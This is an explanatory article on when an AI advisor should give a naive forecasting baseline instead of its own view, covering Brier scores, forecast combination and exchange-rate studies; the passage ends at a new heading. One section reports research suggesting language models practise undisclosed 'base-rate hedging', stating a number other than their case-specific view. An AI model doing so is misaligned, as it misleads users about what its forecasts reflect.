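# When an AI Advisor Should Give the Naive Baseline Instead of Its Own View

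## Naive baselines and what it means to improve on them

A naive baseline is a forecast from a simple rule, such as that next month's value will equal this month's, or that an event will happen as often as such events usually do. The rule uses only a past value, a frequency or a published price. Meteorologists, economists and machine-learning researchers treat such baselines as the standard that a more elaborate forecast has to beat. Anyone who gives advice, including an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, also has to decide whether to give the baseline instead of their own answer when they are unlikely to beat it.

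Suppose that in early December 2026, with the euro near $1.09, a user asks an assistant what the euro will be worth in dollars in three months. The assistant might predict $1.13, arguing that the dollar is overvalued. It might make the same prediction but add that much depends on interest rates and energy prices. It might refuse, saying that nobody can predict exchange rates. Or it might answer "about $1.09, where it is now, because forecasters rarely beat that".

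Professional currency strategists give their own views. According to CFi.CN's *美元强势超预期 外汇预测将走弱时间推至2027* (2026), a Chinese report on that month's Reuters poll, strategists expected $1.10 in three months and $1.14 in a year. Five months earlier, according to Reuters' *Dollar bulls gain ground even as most FX strategists still expect weakness* (2026), their median forecast was $1.16 for the end of September, a rise of 2%, and $1.17 for the end of the year. That rise implies a rate of about $1.14 on the day of the poll, which is what "no change" would have forecast. Measured against the early-December rate, "no change" was about five cents too high and the strategists' year-end forecast was about eight cents too high. One poll is weak evidence about who forecasts better, but the much longer record of exchange-rate forecasts also mostly favours "no change" over similar periods.

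An advisor's own view is the forecast it forms by reasoning about the case. The advisor has an edge if that view contains information that improves on the baseline when the outcome is not yet known. Whether it has an edge depends on the choice of baseline and the measure of improvement.

### Four baselines

"About $1.09" is a persistence forecast: the next value will equal the latest one. It suits quantities that wander without a level to return to, such as exchange rates and share indices over days or months. The pure case is a random walk without drift, a series whose next step averages zero whatever anyone knows today. Write *y* for today's value, *f* for the forecast and σ² for the variance of the step. The expected squared error of the forecast is

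(*f* − *y*)² + σ²

No forecaster can reduce σ². The other term is zero when the forecast *f* equals today's value *y* and positive otherwise, so any forecast above or below today's value increases the expected error. Actual exchange rates need not be exact random walks, so a forecaster could beat this baseline, but someone has to demonstrate it.

The usual baseline for a yes-or-no event is the base rate, meaning how often the outcome has occurred in similar past cases. If 30% of comparable bills have become law, the baseline forecast for a new bill is 30%. Weather forecasters call this climatology. The forecaster still has to choose which cases count as similar, and that choice can matter a good deal, since bills with government backing may pass far more often than bills in general.

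A constant forecast of 50% needs no data. It is a reasonable baseline for a yes/no question that has no usable history, or one where nothing distinguishes the two sides, like a coin toss, but it is easy to beat on other questions.

Where people trade on an outcome, the market price is another naive baseline, and it already reflects the judgment of traders with money at stake. A prediction-market contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins and trades at 62 cents implies that the candidate has roughly a 62% chance of winning. For a share price over a few days, the market price and the persistence forecast are practically the same number.

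Central banks use these rules openly. In *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026), the European Central Bank and its national partners hold the exchange rate at $1.17 through 2028, its average over the ten working days to 21 May. They take oil prices from futures markets, which gives an average of $96.9 a barrel in 2026, falling to $77.1 in 2028. One new type of carbon allowance had no meaningful trading, so staff used the European Commission's assumption instead. These figures all appear under the heading "Technical assumptions", so a reader has no reason to mistake $1.17 for an opinion about the euro. The $1.17 assumption was about eight cents above the rate in early December, as far off as the strategists' year-end figure. A baseline can miss badly in a single case, but the argument for using one rests on its average performance over many cases.

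### The Brier score and the skill score

The most common measure of error for yes/no events is the Brier score. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

If 30 of 100 events happen and a forecaster says 30% every time, the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 for each event that happens and 0.3² = 0.09 for each that does not. The average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. In general, a forecaster who always states the base rate π scores π(1 − π). Always stating a different probability *p* adds (*p* − π)² to that, so a constant 50% scores 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 on the same events.

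The skill score compares a forecaster with the baseline. Jolliffe and Stephenson define it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* as 1 − *B*/*B*ref, where *B* is the forecaster's Brier score and *B*ref is the baseline's. A forecaster who scores 0.17 on these events, against a base-rate score of 0.21, has a skill score of about 0.19, which means their error is 19% lower than the baseline's. A negative skill score means that the user would have done better with the baseline.

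When outcomes are lopsided, a low Brier score alone doesn't show that a forecaster has skill. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% scores 0.0196. That is less than a tenth of the 0.21 scored by a forecaster who always says 30% for an event that happens 30% of the time, but neither can tell one case from another.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a milder version of this with real questions. Six language models answered 3,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket without searching or seeing the market price. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216, which puts the models' skill at roughly 11% to 15%. This standard is slightly harsh, because the base rate was calculated from the outcomes themselves,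 which no forecaster could have known beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.234, which is better than a constant 50% forecast but worse than the base rate, so it looks skilful only when compared with the 50% forecast.

Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that different uninformed forecasts earn different Brier scores, so there is no single benchmark for skill. They suggest that the most rational test may be whether a forecaster beats the best uninformed forecast.

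A baseline built from plenty of data can still make a forecaster look better than it should. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert describes the reference as a "fallback", the forecast people would issue if they did not have the one under test. He warns that the long-run average is often a poor choice where the data have a trend. As an example, he scores a weather model's forecasts of average European summer temperature for each year from 1983 to 2009, using a relative of the Brier score that works for temperatures. The model's error was 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the long-run record and 0.179 for a rule that started from the previous summer. The same forecasts therefore had 36% less error than the long-run record but only 23% less than the previous-summer rule.

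A high correlation can mislead in the same way. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, trained regressions and neural networks to predict the next day's close of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. The predictions of every type of model correlated with the actual closes at about 0.997. Simply repeating today's close, the persistence forecast, gives the same correlation because tomorrow's index is nearly always close to today's, so the 0.997 was no evidence of an edge. The persistence forecast had a typical error of 53.16 index points, while the best network averaged 53.97. When the researchers combined several networks and formally tested the difference, they could not rule out chance, so the result does not prove that the networks were worse.

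### Calibration without information

The Brier score mixes two abilities that an advisor can have separately. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, we first group a forecaster's predictions by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. The name is confusing because reliability measures miscalibration, so a higher number is worse. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, π. It is large when the forecaster can separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which depends only on the questions.

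In the earlier example, 30 of 100 events happen. An advisor might know enough to sort all 100 into two halves, with 5 events happening in the first and 25 in the second. The table compares two ways of using this knowledge with two constant forecasts.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill against base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
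| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | −19% |
| 10% for the first half, 50% for the second | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 0% for the first half, 80% for the second | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 | −5% |

A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. The stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but they don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. So calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster does better than the baseline.

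The bottom row matters more for an advisor deciding whether to trust its own view. Someone who says 0% and 80% has real information, exactly as much as someone who says 10% and 50%, and still does worse than the base rate, because overconfidence costs more than the information is worth. The repair is fairly easy for anyone with a record of past forecasts: replace "80%" with the 50% that such forecasts turned out to deserve. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, while resolution does not improve this way. An advisor that cannot tell the cases apart gains nothing from adjusting its numbers except a return to the base rate. (How far an advisor should move from the baseline towards its own view is a separate calculation, and it turns on how large the edge is.)

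Li and colleagues report the three parts for Claude Opus on the later questions as 0.012 (miscalibration) − 0.034 (resolution) + 0.215 (uncertainty) = 0.193. The miscalibration was small, and resolution was only about a sixth of what a perfect forecaster would have achieved. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the score only to 0.181, so the model's main limitation was a shortage of information about individual questions.

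### Missing facts and unknown outcomes

An advisor may be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact that exists somewhere, such as the rate the user's bank charged last week. It should then look the fact up or ask for it. Other questions are about outcomes that have not happened yet. For these the advisor can only offer a forecast, and a baseline may be the best one available.

The request about the euro involves both problems. Today's exchange rate is a fact, but nobody knows what the rate will be in March. An assistant without live data, whose information stopped in May, might sincerely answer "about where it is now" and give $1.17. That would be a persistence forecast from the wrong starting point, already about eight cents off at the start of the three months. The assistant needs to look up the rate before applying the rule. The opposite mistake is to say that it can't answer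 because it has no current data, which falsely implies that current data would show where the euro will be in March.

Many questions fall between these cases. Next week's company results are already in a spreadsheet that a few employees can see, and an outside forecaster may find useful hints in public figures. An event that happened after a model's training data ended is as uncertain as the future to a model working from memory, but the user could look it up in a minute. Researchers use this when they test forecasting on recently settled questions, as Li and colleagues did. A question settled before the training data ended is a poor test because the model may remember the answer instead of forecasting it.

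### Deference, abstention and hedging

Deference means giving the baseline as the forecast and saying that it is the baseline, as in "About $1.09, where it is now, because forecasters rarely beat that." Abstention means giving no forecast. An advisor can do either because it doubts its ability to predict exchange rates, but someone budgeting for a trip in March needs a number. If the advisor abstains, they must find one alone, perhaps from a source that is more confident but has no better record. A deferring answer can also be included in a Brier score or an average of squared errors along with everyone else's, whereas a scorer has to decide separately how to treat a refusal because it has no error to calculate.

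Hedging has an everyday meaning and a technical one. In everyday use, an advisor hedges by qualifying its own view, for example by saying that the euro may well reach $1.13, although several risks could change the picture. The advisor still steers the user towards $1.13, and if the qualifications are vague enough, no outcome could count against its view.

In the technical sense that Jolliffe and Stephenson use, a forecaster hedges by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Hedging can't improve a forecaster's expected Brier score, for which lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Scores with this property are called proper.

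An advisor that gives the baseline as its own estimate is hedging in this sense only if it still believes a different number after taking its own record into account. Suppose its reasoning about a bill suggests 45%, the base rate is 30%, and such reasoning has never helped. Then 30% is its considered belief, and stating 30% conceals nothing. If it still believes 45%, presenting 30% as its own estimate would be hedging.

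The label matters because a forecaster can drift towards the baseline without disclosing it. Li and colleagues found that the four Claude models tended to make large errors on the same questions. The correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.53 on the earlier questions and 0.75 on the later ones. The researchers take this increase as a sign of shared "base-rate hedging", in which all the models stay near the general frequency. The evidence is indirect, since models with similar training could also share mistaken beliefs about particular events. But if this interpretation is right, a user who received "35%" from one of these models could not tell whether the number reflected anything about the case or only how often such events happen.

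## How much weight an advisor's own view deserves

An advisor can start from the baseline and move part of the way towards its own view, rather than choosing one or the other. How far it should move depends on how well views of that kind have predicted outcomes before. If accuracy is measured by squared error, a short formula gives the distance.

### The weighting rule

Call the baseline *b*, the own view *m* and the outcome *y*. For a yes/no event, *b* and *m* are probabilities and *y* is 1 or 0. The advisor forecasts

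*b* + *w*(*m* − *b*)

where a weight *w* of 0 gives the bare baseline and a weight of 1 gives the full own view. Write E for the average over many questions of the same kind. The expected squared error is

E[(*y* − *b*)²] − 2*w* E[(*y* − *b*)(*m* − *b*)] + *w*² E[(*m* − *b*)²]

The first term is the baseline's error. The second is the benefit of moving, which exists only if outcomes tend to fall on the same side of the baseline as the own view. The third is the cost of moving at all. The benefit grows in proportion to *w* and the cost grows with its square, so a small enough step towards an informative view always helps, while a large step can do harm. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

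*w*\* = E[(*y* − *b*)(*m* − *b*)] / E[(*m* − *b*)²]

If the baseline is calibrated and the advisor's own view adds no information to it, the numerator is zero and so is *w*\*. A blend of the two beats the baseline only if the weight on the advisor's view lies between 0 and 2*w*\*. Giving that view alone means a weight of 1, so it beats the baseline only if *w*\* exceeds one half. An advisor whose best weight is 0.3 has real information, but its users would still do better with the baseline than with the advisor's view alone.

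In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed the same correction for human judgement. In their example, a publisher guesses that a book will sell 12,000 copies, when books in its category sell 4,000 on average. The publisher also believes they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 between predictions and outcomes, and use it as the weight on the publisher's guess. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

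The correlation equals *w*\* if the baseline is the average outcome and the predictions are as spread out as the outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky argue that intuitive predictions are usually this spread out because people match the prediction to their impression. For example, they give a manuscript in the top 5% for quality a sales forecast in the top 5%. An advisor whose cautious views are already closer to the baseline deserves a higher weight for the same correlation.

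A publisher might object that corrected forecasts will almost never predict a runaway bestseller. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can't catch a few exceptional cases without wrongly flagging many ordinary ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an advisor answers many yes/no questions whose base rate is 30%. Its own view, *m*, is 10% on half of them and 50% on the other half, so *m* is always 20 points from the baseline, *b*, and E[(*m* − *b*)²] is 0.2² = 0.04.

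If the advisor's views carry no information, events happen 30% of the time whatever probability the advisor has in mind. The best weight on its own view is then 0. Answering with that view instead of the 30% baseline raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, which is as bad as answering 50% every time.

Now suppose the advisor knows a little, so that events happen 25% of the time when its view is 10%, and 35% of the time when its view is 50%. The numerator is the average of (−0.05)(−0.2) and (0.05)(0.2), which is 0.01, so *w*\* is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. The blended forecasts are then 25% and 35%, which match the actual frequencies.

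| Weight on own view | Forecasts | Brier score, no information | Brier score, a little information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 25% or 35% | 0.2125 | 0.2075 |
| 0.5 | 20% or 40% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10% or 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Even with the little information it has, an advisor that gives only its own view scores 0.02 worse than the baseline, while the best blend scores only 0.0025 better. Trusting the view completely therefore loses eight times as much as the best blend gains. An advisor that can't tell which column applies should use the average of the two best weights, which is 0.125 if it thinks the columns are equally likely.

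### Combining forecasts

Economists know this calculation from the theory of forecast combination. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each by its past errors, and concluded that the combination can have a lower squared error than either original. For two unbiased forecasts, their best weight is the same as *w*\*. The advisor's own view gets positive weight whenever the correlation between its errors and the baseline's is lower than the baseline's typical error divided by the own view's. So a view that is less accurate than the baseline can still deserve some weight if it tends to go wrong on different questions.

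The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news and averages several language-model forecasts. On a set of heavily traded prediction markets, the system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. But the best combination of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106, better than either alone. On market questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the system scored better than the market price, and its weight in the best combination was 0.87, although the interval ran from 0.42 to 1.

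Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found almost no room for such a blend. They recorded search results for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026 and later gave them to four language models, with the market prices removed. Over all the scored forecasts, the market had a Brier score of 0.199 and the average of the four models 0.224. A half-and-half blend scored 0.205, and a blend with 20% on the models scored 0.200. Those figures imply a best weight on the models of about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero given the rounding. (Gemini 3.8 Flash, when shown the price, kept about half of its disagreement with it.)

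The gap between 0.33 and 0.02 probably has several causes, including different systems and different markets. Leaked outcomes could be another, because the AIA tests used questions that had already settled. Only about 1.65% of search results revealed later information, by the AIA report's estimate. But Tao and colleagues found that when searches were rerun after settlement, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of questions, despite date filters. Whatever the causes, a weight measured for one system on one kind of question is a poor guide to the right weight for a different system or kind of question.

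When the best weight on the advisor's own view, *w*\*, is zero, econometricians say that the baseline "encompasses" that view. *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) describes a regression-based test for this, and *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) extends the approach to probabilities. The simplest version regresses the baseline's error, *y* − *b*, on the difference between the advisor's view and the baseline, *m* − *b*. The slope estimates *w*\*.

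A positive slope doesn't always mean that the advisor knows something. If market prices were too extreme, an advisor that answered 50% to everything would earn a positive weight, because it would pull the price back towards the middle. Clements and Harvey therefore recommend a regression that lets the baseline's own coefficient vary:

*y* = α + β₁*b* + β₂*m* + error

The advisor's view adds information if β₂ is above zero. In this version, an uninformed advisor no longer gets credit just because the baseline is miscalibrated.

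The test was applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel that reports, among other things, the probability that US output will fall. For the next quarter, the panel's average encompassed every individual tested except one, so most of those forecasters, if asked privately about a recession, could have quoted the average without losing any information that the test could detect. But some of the comparisons used only slightly more than sixty forecasts, and a sample that small can easily miss a small advantage in an individual's forecasts.

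### How many questions it takes to verify a small edge

The advisor in the worked example has a true edge of 0.0025 on the Brier score. To verify it, someone would subtract the blend's squared error from the baseline's on each question and test whether the average difference is above zero. This is difficult because the difference varies widely from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.0456, some eighteen times its average.

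The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the gain in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The average must then be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power), which requires

(2.8 × 0.0456 / 0.0025)² ≈ 2,600 questions

An advisor that settled one question a day would need about seven years. The questions also have to be independent, because fifty about the same election provide much less evidence than fifty about unrelated events.

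Testing only whether the advisor's own view contains any information takes fewer questions. The regression test for a weight above zero needs about 650 in this example, because it includes no penalty for moving away from the baseline. If the views of 10% and 50% carry no information, about 165 questions are enough to show that they score worse than the baseline. So an advisor can find out fairly quickly that its unadjusted views are harmful, but it needs many more questions to find out that a cautious blend of them with the baseline is useful.

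In practice, the advisor also has to estimate the weight. With 100 past questions, the estimate of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.23. Errors of that size remove, on average, 0.0021 of the 0.0025 gain. With fewer than about 83 questions, an advisor that uses the weight estimated from its record will do worse on average than one that gives the baseline.

This is a version of the forecast combination puzzle, the finding in economics that carefully estimated weights often do worse than a plain average. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Smith and Wallis trace the puzzle to the extra uncertainty from estimating the weights. In a small example from the AIA results, the fitted combination of system and market scored 0.079 on ForecastBench questions left out of the fitting, slightly worse than the 0.075 the system scored alone.

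The exact weight matters little. In the example, using 0.15 or 0.35 instead of 0.25 worsens the result by only 0.0004. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues more generally that two sets of weights must be "surprisingly disparate" for their forecasts to differ meaningfully.

An advisor without a record does better to start with the weight that similar forecasters' views have deserved on similar questions than to split the difference between the baseline and its own view. For many financial questions, that weight is close to zero. In the worked example, an equal split gains nothing if the advisor knows a little and loses 0.01 if it knows nothing. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed fifty years of research in *Forecast combinations* and found that equal weights are hard to beat, but that research mostly combines forecasts that are each competitive, and they warn that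 adding an inaccurate forecast can make the combination worse.

### Choosing the reference class

A base rate depends on which cases count as similar, so an advisor that defers to one has still made a judgement. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout there, so the probability that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a boy scout or a Canadian.

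(The numbers actually settle the question. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers if nobody belonged to both groups, and there were only ten, so Alfred must have paid. Here a minute's reasoning about the case beats every available base rate, but a small change to the figures would bring the problem back.)

An advisor that refuses to use base rates still faces the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. An advisor's own view of a bill's chances also depends on which earlier bills the advisor has in mind, and the user has less chance to see and challenge that choice.

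An advisor that makes many forecasts can also test its choice of class. Suppose one class gives 20% and another gives 40% for the same large group of cases. Once the outcomes are known, the advisor can correct at least one of these numbers, because the frequency in that group can't match both. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this step prevents two equally well-supported models from disagreeing substantially about a large share of cases. They accept that it doesn't settle a single case like Alfred's.

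Kahneman and Tversky describe a trade-off in choosing the reference class for a single question. A broad class, such as all hardcover novels, has plenty of data but may have little in common with the book in question, while a narrow class, such as books by the same author, is a closer match but may be too small. They also suggest predicting a different quantity if the original is hard to compare across cases. For example, the percentage by which projects exceed their budgets is easier to compare between technologies than development costs are. An advisor should choose the class before forming its own view, because otherwise it can pick the class that agrees with what it already thinks. If two reasonable classes give 20% and 40%, it should report both figures.

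### When the world changes

Baselines assume that the future will resemble the past, and they fail when it doesn't. Sometimes the only problem is a poor choice of baseline. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* describes a question from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, about whether the number of registered Syrian refugees would exceed 250,000 before April 2013. The count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, yet several of the author's teammates put the probability at 75%. The count passed 250,000 six months early. "No change" would have been a bad forecast, but extending the recent trend was nearly as simple and needed no special insight.

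A real break, such as a war or a new law, is a harder case. The advisor can then argue that it knows something the baseline can't yet reflect. The same author had to forecast the United Nations food price index for September 2012. Past monthly changes suggested a 45% chance of a rise, a 45% chance of a fall and a 10% chance of no change. After reports of a drought in the United States, the author moved ten percentage points from a fall to a rise, and the index rose. One success proves little, but it was sensible to start with the past frequencies, identify the new fact and make a limited adjustment for it.

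Tao and colleagues give examples of new information improving forecasts and of a plausible story making them worse. When early reviews put a video game's or film's average score above the threshold in a question, the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market was still below 50%. But before Norway's central bank raised interest rates, the models kept returning to notes about softer inflation while the market correctly moved toward expecting a rise. An advisor can more easily justify departing from the baseline when it can name a dated fact and explain why the baseline doesn't include it.

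Changing conditions also affect the weight. Wang and colleagues report that weights that adapt over time can help after a break, but estimating them from a short window of recent forecasts makes them noisier. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of language models on prediction markets, suggests varying the weights with how long a market has been open and how uncertain it is. This is reasonable in principle, but each added category needs its own record, which can require hundreds of questions.

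### If everyone copies the market price

Market prices are informative because traders spend time and money on research. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop being informative. By this argument, an assistant that tells millions of people to accept the market price could weaken the baseline it relies on.

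The argument doesn't show that an uninformed advisor should give its own view. Trading on a view without an edge adds noise to the price and usually loses the trader money. Tao and colleagues simulated trades based on forecasts that four language models had made without seeing the price. When the simulation sold each position at the next data collection, about two days later, every model's trades lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar staked after trading costs.

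The weighting rule also adjusts if fewer people do research. As the price gets worse, those who still do research disagree with it more successfully, so their *w*\* rises and they have a reason to trade again. This correction could be slow because small edges take so long to verify, and a thinly traded market, where the price was a weak baseline to begin with, may never attract enough researchers.

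The weight an advisor's own view deserves also depends on the advisor's role. Someone who asks about an election wants the most accurate number, which may be a prediction market's price. A survey that averages many forecasts needs independent ones, and a participant who submits last month's average adds no new information. The same advisor can reasonably give its own view to the survey and the baseline to the user.

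### Reasons, scenarios and unequal stakes

Many people who ask about the euro want to know what could move it, which "about $1.09" doesn't explain. An advisor can give that baseline as its forecast and still explain that a cut in US interest rates would probably push the euro up. It may have good grounds for this conditional claim even if it can't predict the cut. It is safer to give the baseline before the scenarios, because detailed knowledge of a case can make the general record seem irrelevant, as Kahneman and Tversky warn.

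A user may also need a range, and the baseline's past errors provide one. Kahneman and Tversky calculate how much the advisor's own view should narrow it. Under standard statistical assumptions, the width is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.40 leaves the range 92% as wide as before. Intuitive ranges tend to be far too narrow. In the studies they cite, the truth typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time, rather than the expected 2%.

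The last objection is that squared error treats an error of a given size as equally bad in either direction and for every user. For yes/no events, the advisor can mostly leave users to account for this when they decide. Suppose protection against an event costs $40 and the event would cost $100, so protection is worth buying if the probability is above 40%. In the worked example, a user who follows the advisor's own view of 50% spends $40 to avoid an expected loss of $35, while the baseline and the blend both lead to the right choice. If protection costs $33, a user who follows the baseline of 30% misses a $2 saving that they would get by following either the blend of 35% or the advisor's own view. A small improvement in the forecast is therefore valuable to users whose decisions are close to the threshold, but makes no difference to most others.

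Single-number forecasts are harder to separate from the stakes. An American budgeting for a trip to France may mind running short more than having money left over, and could sensibly plan for a rate of $1.15. The advisor should still give $1.09 as the forecast and present the extra six cents as a safety margin, so that the traveller doesn't mistake caution for a prediction that the euro will rise. If the advisor has to give one number that already allows for the stakes, *w*\* is no longer the right weight. Wang and colleagues cite work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights then depend strongly on how unequal the losses from forecasting too high and too low are, and on how skewed the forecast errors are.

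## Human experts and statistical models against naive forecasts

An advisor without a track record of its own can start with how well other forecasters have done on the same kind of question. Experts and statistical models have struggled to beat naive forecasts of exchange rates, politics and the course of people's lives. Weather forecasters beat naive forecasts easily for the next few days but hardly at all for next month.

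### Exchange rates

After the major currencies began to float in 1973, economists built models that explained exchange rates using money supplies, incomes, interest rates, inflation and trade balances. The models fitted past data reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether they could also forecast. It re-estimated each model every month from November 1976 to June 1981, using the data available by then, and forecast the dollar's rate against the mark, the pound, the yen and a basket of currencies up to twelve months ahead.

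They tried three economic models, several ways of extrapolating a rate from its past, and the forward rate, which is the price traders agree today for a later exchange. In the main comparison, only the twelve-month forward rate for the mark had a smaller typical error than "no change". The table shows the errors, in per cent, for a version of the three economic models that uses price levels instead of money supplies.

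| Exchange rate | No change, 1 month | Economic models, 1 month | No change, 12 months | Economic models, 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 to 3.78 | 12.98 | 15.25 to 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 to 4.42 | 18.31 | 20.55 to 21.80 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 to 2.94 | 9.96 | 12.28 to 14.77 |
| Dollar/basket | 1.99 | 2.18 to 2.48 | 8.65 | 9.45 to 10.48 |

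The economic models failed to beat the naive forecast even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual future values of inputs such as interest rates, which a forecaster would normally have to predict. Errors in predicting the inputs therefore can't explain the failure. This should also make an advisor careful with conditional forecasts. "The euro will probably rise if US interest rates fall" may be accurate for the hours after an announcement but of little use for predicting the exchange rate a year later.

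A few variants did beat "no change", one by 2% for the basket at twelve months and another by 4.8% for the yen. But Meese and Rogoff tried a great many variants, and none won consistently. The one that won for the basket also slightly beat "no change" for the mark at one month and the yen at six months, but not for either at twelve. Combining forecasts in pairs was no more reliable. Some pairs beat "no change", but none did so for more than one exchange rate.

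Meese and Rogoff doubted that exchange rates follow a random walk exactly, but pointed out that a model that has to estimate the departures from one can lose more accuracy through estimation error than it gains by including them. Estimation error can't be the main reason the economic models forecast worse than a random walk, though. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they took the models' coefficients from economic theory instead of estimating them, and the models still did worse at horizons under twelve months.

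They also said that "no change" does not predict well. If the euro moved as much as the mark did then, a one-year forecast of "about $1.09" would typically be wrong by 14 cents.

*Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compared five machine-learning models with a "no change" forecast of the monthly exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars. The models were linear regression and four methods that combine many decision trees, all trained only on past values of the rate. Over the 18 months to May 2026, the "no change" forecast had a typical error of 0.0158 Canadian dollars. The models' errors were larger, ranging from 0.0197 for linear regression to 0.0235 for XGBoost, one of the tree-based methods.

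The paper nevertheless reports that linear regression significantly beat "no change", with a test statistic of 3.06. This contradicts its error figures, because by the paper's definition the statistic is positive only if the model has the lower average squared error, and linear regression's typical error was 25% higher. The sign is probably reversed, which would mean linear regression was significantly worse than "no change". All the ensemble methods also lost to "no change", two of them significantly at the 5% level.

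"No change" won here even though the test put it at a disadvantage. Agyekum and colleagues forecast each month's average rate from the previous month's average. As Meese and Rogoff warned, successive changes in the monthly averages of a random walk are positively correlated, and a model can exploit that correlation. An advisor would do better to start from the latest daily rate, which for a pure random walk halves the expected squared error of a forecast for next month's average.

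Shorter horizons and news reports didn't help models forecast the level of exchange rates either. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) used a language model to label 927 articles about the two countries' central banks, then gave the labels and market data to tree-based models. The best model explained 91.5% of the variation in the rate one hour ahead, while a forecast of "no change" explained 99.9%. The best model's typical error was more than eight times the baseline's at one hour and about two and a half times at 24 hours.

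Part of that gap probably comes from the models' design. They predicted the rate itself, and tree-based models build a forecast from groups of past observations, which loses some of the precision of the current rate. A model that predicted the change from the current rate could at least fall back on predicting no change. This is a good reason for any advisor to start from the baseline and adjust it, since a forecast built from scratch may discard the most useful number available.

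Kodeih and colleagues had more success with direction. Their models predicted whether the rate would rise over the next hour with 66% accuracy, compared with 63% for always answering "no". But the data included weekends, when the market is closed for about 48 hours and the researchers mostly carried the last rate forward. If the rate rose in half of the other hours, answering "no" at weekends and "yes" at all other times would be right 64% of the time. The success rates of this simple rule on rises and non-rises would average 0.72, and the best one-hour model scored 0.721 on the same measure. The model may have learned something else, but it could have achieved nearly the same scores just by detecting when the market was closed.

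The 24-hour result is harder to dismiss, at 63% against 58% for repeating the latest direction. However, 24-hour forecasts made every hour overlap heavily. The one-hour test covered about 2,500 hours, or little more than a hundred separate days, which is too few to establish a five-point advantage.

Published results can make stock-market models look more skilful than they are. Sitaula and Opitz, whose neural networks failed to beat a forecast of "no change" on the S&P 500, list three practices that cause this. Some researchers smooth the prices used to score the forecasts, some leave out the naive baseline, and some train a model many times and report only the best run. They estimate that these practices together can reduce the reported error from about 55 index points to 34. Their own tests show how reporting only the best run can mislead. The best of 180 runs of one type of network had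 an error of 52.99, just below the baseline's 53.16, but every version of that network was worse than the baseline on average.

### Ranking currencies instead of predicting a rate

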